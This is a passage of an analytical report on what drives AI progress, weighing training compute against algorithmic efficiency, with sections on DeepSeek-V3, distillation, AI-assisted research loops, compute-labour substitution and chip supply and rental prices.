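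These figures also fit the overall pace of progress. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods added 0.30 units a year, and fivefold annual growth in compute added 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27. On the central estimate, the two contributed about equally.

However, the uncertainty is very large. The oldest Llama generation implies a fivefold yearly gain in efficiency, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 figure least because they can't explain why compute seems to help that generation so much less. But they have no strong reason to exclude it, so the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The table shows what these estimates imply for compute's share of progress if physical compute grows fivefold a year.

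| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, low | 1.8 times | 73% |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 61% |
| Ho and colleagues, high | 5.3 times | 49% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, low | none | 100% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central | 6 times | 47% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, high | 50 times | 29% |

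In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) conclude that compute explains a much higher share of performance at the frontier, 80 to 90 per cent. They studied the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression separates the effect of training compute from improvements shared by the whole field, lasting advantages of particular developers, and factors specific to each model. Ten times the compute raises a model's log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 per cent.

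Shared methods improved about 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of their data, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Compute gets a larger share mainly because the researchers compare the top-scoring models, whose compute rose almost 5,000-fold over the period. That number may be too high. The early leader was Llama 2 70B, and even if Meta had trained it on no more text than Chinchilla, a 5,000-fold rise would put GPT-4.5's compute at nearly ten times the highest outside estimate. But if compute grew only 500-fold, its share under the simple accounting would only fall from 81 to 76 per cent.

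Methods matter far more away from the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fairly low score on the same test fell by a factor of 50. With smaller developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. So better methods can let a lab match last year's capability with much less compute, but labs have reached the highest scores mostly by using more compute.

The remainder that researchers credit to methods in these estimates includes both new insights and things that money can buy, such as better training data and the compute that a reasoning model uses to answer a question. Cunningham and colleagues cite researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Every model that advanced the frontier in the *Rosetta Stone* data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, but the formula includes only training compute. Any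 gain from longer reasoning is therefore counted as better methods, even though longer reasoning takes more compute.

### Testing the old methods again

Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, studied this more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They rebuilt older training methods and compared them with newer ones to see which changes had produced the 22,000-fold gain.

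The researchers began with ablation experiments, replacing one part of a system at a time. They used a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. For each change, they measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss. The older method of representing each word's position in a passage needed 44 per cent more. An older activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, needed 17 per cent more. Moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range made a difference of 87 per cent. Several common schedules for adjusting the size of training steps differed by less than 5 per cent.

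The team also compared its modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the individual improvements predicted a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together, so testing only the engine would overestimate how much engines had improved. Adding generous estimates from other studies for changes the team didn't test, such as better data, brought the total gain at this small scale to about 76-fold, but the historical estimate is nearly 300 times larger.

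The scaling experiments suggest where most of the missing gain came from. The team trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes, up to about 20 and 29 million parameters, and fitted the same kind of curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here C is training compute and 1.9 is the floor that no model can get below. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's efficiency advantage grows roughly as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times to reach a loss 2.5 above it.

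Most other changes helped small models about as much as large ones. When the team reversed four improvements made since 2017, the resulting "retro" Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's.

The other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text. It gives similar results to the 2020 rule in the range where researchers had tested the 2020 rule. Beyond that range, a lab that follows the 2020 rule wastes more and more compute on extra parameters as its budget grows.

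Gundlach's team then extended its curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a typical compute budget of a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at the 2023 scale | Share of the gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers scaled by the 2020 advice | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
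| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain. The difference between 3,360 and 22,000, a factor of 6.5, could come from better data, from many small innovations that the study didn't count, or from errors in the exponents.

Those errors could be large. The team's biggest Transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual 6 × N × D rule, so the extrapolation covers a further 65,000-fold increase in compute. If the true gap between the exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger than measured, and the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be anything from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The figure of 3,360 is therefore very uncertain. The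 finding that the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain is more reliable, because it held in every variant the team tried.

### Why scaling and insight are hard to separate

A small example based on the experimental results shows how scale dependence affects the shares of progress credited to compute and methods. One unit is the compute the Transformer needed to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor. By the fitted curve, it needed about 27 units to reach 2.5. The table shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match each result.

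| | 1 unit of compute | 27 units of compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 27 |
| Transformer | 7.9 | about 780 |

A Transformer with 27 units of compute is worth 3.7 times what it would be if methods and compute were separate factors, which would be 7.9 × 27, or about 213. The extra gain appears only when both are present, and how an analyst credits it depends on the order of events. Compute gets 50 per cent of the total progress if the field scales LSTMs first and invents the Transformer later, but 69 per cent if it invents the Transformer first and then scales it. The numbers in the table are the same either way, so better data would not settle which share is right.

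Researchers at Google published the Transformer in 2017, and labs then scaled it for years. Its advantage over older methods grew with scale, and the standard accounting counted that growth as algorithmic progress, even at labs that invented nothing. Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore have come from labs using larger budgets to get more out of two old ideas.

The results suggest that a few ideas matter enormously and most others matter little. The Transformer, for example, made 27 units of compute as effective as 780 would have been without it.

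The extra gain also should not be added to what a scaling law already predicts. When a lab trains a larger Transformer today, the corrected Chinchilla formula already describes the improvement. The advantage grows only in comparison with an LSTM. The study illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. A series of ever larger models of this kind gains about 63 per cent in efficiency each year relative to LSTMs. Its yearly gain relative to ordinary Transformers is zero, because its advantage over them stays constant at twofold.

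Scale dependence therefore matters more for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing than for predicting a lab's next model. Under the standard accounting, progress credited to methods would continue. But if much of that progress came from larger compute budgets, it would slow too.

Small developers have also benefited less from the same published ideas, because they could not afford the scale at which those ideas help most. Gundlach's team estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have become only about 20 times more efficient over the decade, while chips following Moore's law would have improved 32-fold.

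### When better methods stop paying

Cunningham and colleagues express the difference in two short equations. The first is the standard accounting:

C = A × T   (6)

C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. An analyst who knows C and T can calculate A by division. The second equation is a deliberately extreme case of scale dependence:

C = min(A, T) × T   (7)

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough compute to use them.

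Suppose that A is 10 and T is 100. Compute then stops growing, while researchers triple the quality of algorithms every year.

| Year | Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Capability by equation (6) | Capability by equation (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 270 | 100 | 27,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 810 | 100 | 81,000 | 10,000 |

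For the first two years the equations give the same capability, so nobody could tell from results alone which is true. In the third year A overtakes T, and from then on equation (7) keeps capability at T², or 10,000, however good the algorithms become.

If a lab doubles its compute after year 4, equation (6) predicts that capability also doubles. Equation (7) predicts a fourfold rise, from 10,000 to 40,000, because the larger budget also lets the lab use algorithms that researchers had already found. Those algorithms are an overhang of methods instead of chips. The lab would cause a bigger jump than the standard accounting predicts without contributing any insight of its own.

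The standard accounting would also be wrong about the cause of that jump. An analyst who divides capability by compute would find that A had risen from 100 to 200 and report that half of the progress came from better methods, even though no method had changed.

Equation (7) is too extreme to be a forecast. In the experiments, a Transformer beat an LSTM even at very small scale, and its advantage grew gradually with no sudden limit. Cunningham and colleagues say the experiments "show conclusively" that equation (6) is wrong. That seems too strong given how far the results had to be extrapolated, but the experiments do make equation (6) look doubtful.

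The same paper gives another explanation for the findings, which leads to a less gloomy view of progress without extra compute. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing compute made such methods worth finding. With little compute, they would have had no reason to look for these methods and no way to check that they worked. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on whatever current conditions reward.

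If good algorithms inherently depend on scale, a chip shortage would slow progress from both compute and methods. If that dependence instead reflects what researchers chose to look for, a shortage would slow progress for a while and then redirect research. It is hard to tell from past progress which explanation is right, because frontier training compute has grown almost without a break for over a decade.

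### DeepSeek-V3

The closest thing to a test is a lab that had to work with fewer chips than its rivals. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had limited access to the most advanced chips because of American export controls. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. DeepSeek's final training run used 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 1,900 chips running for two months. Meta's used 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many, on the more powerful H100.

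DeepSeek saved compute by using a mixture of experts, doing much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, and compressing the information the model stores about earlier parts of a text. With these methods, it trained a strong model at a fraction of the usual cost. This fits the idea of directed technical change, since a company short of chips had a strong reason to look for such savings. It also counts against a literal reading of equation (7), in which a developer with little compute would gain nothing from better algorithms beyond a fixed point.

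But DeepSeek's 2.79 million chip-hours is a small amount of compute only in comparison with Meta's, and it leaves out the experiments that came before the final run. Estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues put final runs at about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with similar proportions at Chinese companies. If DeepSeek was typical, developing the model took several times as much compute as the final run.

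One pair of models is also weak evidence about a whole company or country. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer, efficiency differed 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles after allowing for release date. An elevenfold gap between two models from different companies is well within that range. They estimate that DeepSeek, on average, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, an ordinary advantage for a major lab. Microsoft's figure was about 60, though the study also found weak signs that developers who concentrate on smaller models score better on this measure.

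It is also unclear whether the gains from DeepSeek's methods depend on scale. Josephson argues that the most important of these methods work best at scale. His team at the University of Chicago had classified earlier innovations by whether they helped small models. Three that did improved efficiency about 3.5-fold when the team tested them together on a model of about 165 million parameters. Published estimates for the Transformer at large scale are 10- to 50-fold. However, the team did not test a full mixture of experts, and Gundlach's calculation uses a twofold gain for that method at every size. Someone would have to test DeepSeek's methods across a wide range of compute budgets to answer the question.

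DeepSeek-V3 shows that a lab can use new methods to replace a large amount of compute at a given level of capability. That doesn't make extra compute worthless, because a richer lab can apply the same published methods to a much larger run. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whom Josephson quotes, expects labs to do that. He thinks companies usually respond to cheaper training by spending more on it, and the savings end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models".

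## How one lab's scale-up affects later research and rivals

A lab that trains a larger model with known methods may still speed up the development of later models. It can use the same chips for experiments, and researchers can use the model to develop its successor. Customers and investors can pay for the next purchase of chips, and rivals can learn from the model or copy it. None of this is insight in the sense of the insight claim.

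### Compute for experiments

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used roughly 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for scaling experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research, rather than for final training runs. Chips bought for a large run can do this other work before and after it, so a lab that buys compute to scale a known method can also use it to look for new ones.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the first systematic attempt to estimate how much compute it takes to find a new method. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier models in each series. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every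 model in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded how fast the researchers' hardware was, because some ideas need many chips for only a short time.

The original Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. That is roughly 600,000 times fewer operations than tmychow's estimate for GPT-4. Testing ZeRO, a way of spreading one model's training over many chips, took hardly any operations but required hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations.

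Among the others, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold. Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as benefiting from cheaper chips.

Barnett then checked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a strict limit on compute. A cap at either the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, and those that need a substantial number of operations will typically use 10²⁴ operations. Labs already used 10 to 100 times as many chips and operations to train frontier models in 2025.

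Extra compute probably helps a frontier lab more by letting it test many more ideas, and test the promising ones at a scale where it can trust the results, than by making any one discovery possible. Taken at face value, Barnett's results suggest that another large order of chips adds little to a lab's ability to invent things, but he counted only published experiments. He left out failed attempts, preliminary work, later tests at larger scale, post-training methods and everything that closed labs keep secret. The labs' budgets also suggest that experiments take more compute than his figures imply. OpenAI would be unlikely to spend billions of dollars a year on research compute if a few machines were enough.

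### What rivals learn and copy

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can stay competitive, partly by copying the leaders. Methods spread when researchers talk to each other or change employers, and outsiders can reconstruct a method from what a company publishes. There may also be a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's success convinces others that something is possible and worth serious effort.

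A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

But AlphaFold 2 and o1 both used new methods. A lab that only scales known methods has less to leak. Rivals mostly learn from its model whether the next tenfold increase in compute is worth the money, and weak results may discourage them from trying, as GPT-4.5's may have done.

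Rivals can gain more from a scaled-up model by training on its answers, which is usually called distillation. Neither side needs a new insight, because a better model's answers are better training data however its developer improved it. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

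R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 per cent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that this kind of training, called distillation, can save a lab several times the compute across a broad range of tasks. The savings on a single benchmark can be much larger, but distilled models tend to know fewer facts and may do well mainly on the tests their developers had in mind. A leading lab can also make distillation harder for rivals by keeping its best model to itself or selling access only to selected customers.

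Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a lab that learns a rival's whole training recipe on release day needs perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival keeps working in the meantime. Labs with more compute also copy those with less, especially when the latter publish their models.

Epoch AI's doubts about catching up concern which lab leads. If labs all copy each other, they may all advance faster while the gaps between them stay the same, so those doubts don't show that spillovers have little effect on the field's pace.

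Distillation does little to bring forward the first model with a dangerous capability, but it can shorten the time before many other developers have one too. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of cheaper training. Distillation works mostly through the access effect, which is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a model that classified 93 per cent of the images in a standard test correctly, and by 2021 it cost $5. The performance effect is that every developer gets more from the same budget, so the biggest spenders still tend to reach new capabilities first.

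### Revenue and investment

Revenue from a better model can also help pay for its successor. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which capability raises revenue, revenue pays for chips, and chips raise capability. This loop can operate even if nobody improves the methods. They consider it self-evident that individual companies already benefit from it, and cite AI companies' revenue growth of around threefold a year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic moved to secure more compute as demand for its models grew rapidly.

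So far, however, revenue has covered less than half of the cost. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Expenses were also two to three times revenue at two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. Investors paid the difference because they expected later models to earn much more.

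The strength of the loop therefore depends on how investors react to a new model. Suppose each extra dollar spent on compute eventually brings in another 50 cents for compute from customers and investors together. A lab that spends an extra $1 billion then gets $500 million for the next round, $250 million for the one after, and so on, for a long-run total of $2 billion in spending. If each dollar brought in a dollar or more, the spending would sustain itself. Nobody has measured the real figure, and Cunningham and colleagues list it among the things they would like AI companies to reveal.

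Even a good measurement of the effect on one company would overstate the effect on the whole field. Some of the company's revenue and investment would otherwise have gone to rivals, which then have less to spend. The field gains only when a model attracts customers who are new to AI or leads investors to put more money into AI overall.

Labs also have to turn money into working data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition caused at least 20 American data centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026. In *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, Albergotti (2026) reports that several frontier labs worried that spring that they had spent too little on compute. Some had underestimated demand, and others had failed to secure enough power, chips or data centre space. Under those conditions, extra revenue may at first do little more than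 move a lab up the queue for these resources.

### Models that help with research

Labs now use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest improvements. If a better model helps researchers find better methods, and the methods lead to a still better model, progress could speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this loop would have to be to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. Three quantities, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

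return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If both have tripled each year, the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of capability based on the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With a return of 1, the loop can sustain itself only if one extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

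The team compares this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. AI had no clear positive effect on productivity in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later model, Claude Opus 4.8, scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point. Multiplying the three quantities gives roughly 0.56, a little over half the value required for self-sustaining acceleration.

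The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them and writing code is only part of research. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the recent gain per point may be larger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

There is also some evidence that AI systems exhaust the easy improvements quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements with little spending at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

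Tadepalli's result in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is closer to the threshold. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of compute, and shows that both must improve fast enough. If only research per unit of compute improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which slows the research as a whole. If only the share of tasks grows, the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

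In his baseline, efficiency growth divided by research staff growth is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, barely above the required 1. The corresponding ratio for capability is 3.45. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration. The efficiency estimate is the largest source of uncertainty.

The two results differ partly because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps now, while Tadepalli calculates what would eventually happen if past trends continued and AI took over more and more tasks. His model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, and such a shortage is the main reason to doubt that research could speed up without new chips.

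A scale-up can bring later models forward even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling a lab's training compute without changing its methods adds about 4.5 ECI points. If each point raises the lab's research effort by 9 per cent, the doubling would raise it by almost half. Given how the team arrived at the 9 per cent, this is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. Epoch AI described the research gains from using the best models in April 2026 as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

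### How far researchers and compute can replace each other

More compute or more capable AI researchers will speed up progress only so far if the other input stays the same. Economists often describe such limits with a CES production function, where CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research effort, K is research compute, and L is the labour of human or AI researchers. The weight α sets how much compute counts relative to labour. ρ sets how easily one can replace the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and holding either one fixed puts a ceiling on research effort, however much of the other is added.

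If α is one half and ρ is −0.4, which makes σ about 0.71, a lab that gets ten times the compute and keeps the same staff multiplies its research effort by about 2.5. With both inputs set to 1 at the start, the compute term becomes 10^(−0.4), or 0.398, and the staff term stays at 1. Their average is 0.699, and raising that to the power of 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives 2.45. The table shows the result for other elasticities and changes in compute.

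| Elasticity (σ) | Half the compute | Twice the compute | 10 times the compute | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 2.45 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.77 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 3.16 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 0.73 | 1.47 | 4.61 | no ceiling |

Because the weights are equal, the same numbers apply if labour changes and compute stays fixed. The elasticity has little effect on the results unless the change is large, and then its effect is very large.

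Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If labs respond by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. With this approach, they estimated σ at 2.58.

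They also tried a version that counts only experiments close in size to a frontier model. Those experiments became more expensive because frontier models grew faster than compute became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

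The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Epoch AI's later figures suggest it is several times larger than the compute for final runs. This error could distort both estimates, but only if the true ratio changed over time. When Whitfill and Wu measured the price of compute differently, the first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements.

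Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI might speed up its own development, argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute need not tightly limit a software-only acceleration of AI research. He was replying to Epoch AI, which had pointed out that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy. In one study of American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital was 0.7. Epoch AI argued that a similar figure for AI research would stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculates that, with such a figure, research could never run more than about six times as fast as today without more chips.

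Davidson thinks that ceiling is implausibly low. An unlimited number of superhumanly able researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop the unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, so they provide little evidence about a millionfold increase in researchers. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that a lab would progress about six times as fast with researchers who all matched its best one as with researchers who all matched its median one.

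Davidson also argues that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of frontier models count, and that frontier models grow too. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though labs have been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments because training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of compute.

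This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck claim, but total compute for experiments was growing rapidly during that decade, so the record can't show what would happen if that growth stopped. Small experiments are also a poor way to find methods whose benefits depend on scale.

Davidson accepts that compute may eventually limit progress. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, in which case the limit would matter little until AI labour was about 100,000 times human labour. He estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without new hardware.

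The sceptics' view makes buying chips more important for a lab. Suppose AI systems multiply research labour a thousandfold. Doubling the lab's compute would then raise research effort by 91 per cent if the elasticity is 0.71, because compute would be almost the only thing holding research back. The increase would be 41 per cent if the elasticity is 1, and only about 1 per cent if it is 2.58. So if Epoch AI is right about the bottleneck, the lab with the most chips will gain the most from automated research.

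### Whether scarce chips make labs more efficient

Some people argue that a shortage of chips slows progress little because it forces labs to find better methods. Albergotti, a technology editor at Semafor, suggests that the shortage might even lead to major breakthroughs. His example is OpenAI's decision to close Sora, its video generator, and use the compute elsewhere, which shows a lab setting priorities rather than inventing a more efficient method.

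DeepSeek, which had to save compute, is a better example. Epoch AI adds that such a lab can more easily risk an untested method, because a failed training run costs it less. But richer labs can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer all came from Google and OpenAI, two of the organisations with the most compute.

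That record shows that wealth and invention are correlated, but not that compute was the cause. The original Transformer experiments ran on eight chips, which many universities could have afforded. Google may have been first because of the people it employed.

By the rough estimate in the CES table, a lab that loses half its research compute but keeps its staff loses 27 to 33 per cent of its research effort, depending on the elasticity. If it also loses half its training compute, it needs methods twice as efficient to train the model it had planned. At the usual estimate of a threefold gain in efficiency each year, that is about seven and a half months of normal progress. For the shortage not to set the lab back, its reduced research effort would have to produce this extra gain on top of everything it would have found anyway.

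Some directed technical change is likely, and Barnett also expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and give up on poor ideas sooner. In his data, about half of the innovations fit under very strict compute caps, which suggests that these researchers would still find many. This supports the view that a compute shortage slows the search for methods less than proportionally. The lost compute still matters, though, because the lab's training runs are smaller.

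Efficient methods don't reduce a lab's demand for chips either. When DeepSeek's models appeared, Epoch AI and Amodei expected labs to need more chips, while many commentators predicted they would need fewer. Better methods make a very large training run a better investment. They also make AI services cheaper and better, so customers use more of them, especially where AI can replace human labour. Distillation is a partial exception, since it mostly helps developers match capabilities that others have already achieved.

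Supporters of this view often cite the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource, such as coal, after machines become more efficient with it. Epoch AI thinks the comparison is misleading, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total use. It prefers to look directly at AI, where labs' spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. This is strong evidence that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but weaker evidence that efficiency caused the rise, since spending might have grown anyway as investors became more optimistic about AI.

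The pattern could also end. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of American economic output in 2000, then shrank as a share of the economy even though computers kept getting cheaper and faster. Epoch AI thinks the same could happen to AI compute if AI doesn't develop much beyond chatbots and everyone already has a good one. It expects spending to keep rising if AI can take over much more human work, because businesses would have reason to spend on compute what they now spend on wages.

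## Who loses chips when supply is fixed

Labs will probably keep increasing their chip orders. If the buyer is small compared with the market, a standard economics formula shows how much of a new order is met by extra production and how much by chips that other buyers would otherwise have gotten.

### The formula for net addition

Suppose 10 million AI chips are sold worldwide each year, and a lab then orders 100,000 more, or 1 per cent of the market. At the old price there aren't enough chips for everyone, so the price rises until extra production and the chips other buyers give up together cover the order.

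Write ε_S for the supply elasticity and ε_D for the demand elasticity. If the price rises by x per cent, production rises by ε_S × x per cent and other buyers cut their purchases by ε_D × x per cent. These two changes must add up to the 1 per cent that the lab ordered:

ε_S × x + ε_D × x = 1, so x = 1 / (ε_S + ε_D)

Production therefore rises by ε_S / (ε_S + ε_D) per cent of the market. The lab ordered exactly 1 per cent of the market, so the same fraction of its order comes from extra production:

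net addition = order × ε_S / (ε_S + ε_D)

The rest of the order is displacement. The table shows the result for an order of 100,000 chips and a demand elasticity of 1.

| Supply elasticity | Price rise | Net addition | Taken from other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.83% | about 17,000 | about 83,000 |
| 2 | 0.33% | about 67,000 | about 33,000 |

All the elasticities in the table are assumptions, because nobody seems to have published an estimate for AI chips. A supply elasticity of 0 describes factories already running at full capacity. An elasticity of 2 is plausible only over a period long enough to build new factories.

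The demand elasticity matters just as much. Suppose other buyers are very reluctant to give up chips, so that the demand elasticity is 0.2, the same as the supply elasticity. Half the order would then come from extra production, because the price would rise by 2.5 per cent instead of 0.83 and producers would respond to the larger rise. But if the supply elasticity is 0, other buyers lose all 100,000 chips, however reluctant they are. The scarcity claim, taken as a claim about the world's total compute, assumes a supply elasticity of 0 or close to it.

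### What rental prices reveal

Labs rent much of their compute, and renting it became much more expensive in 2026. According to a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026) reports that the head of Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses, said in June that its suppliers would charge about 94 per cent more for Nvidia's newer B200 chip when leases came up for renewal in October.

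By late October, renting a B200 cost about 120 per cent more than in January. The increase was 160 per cent for the H200, which is an H100 with more memory, and 35 per cent for the H100. These figures come from the data company Ornn, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143 per cent for the H200 and 54 per cent for the H100. It also says prices fell in the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis recorded a sharp rise.

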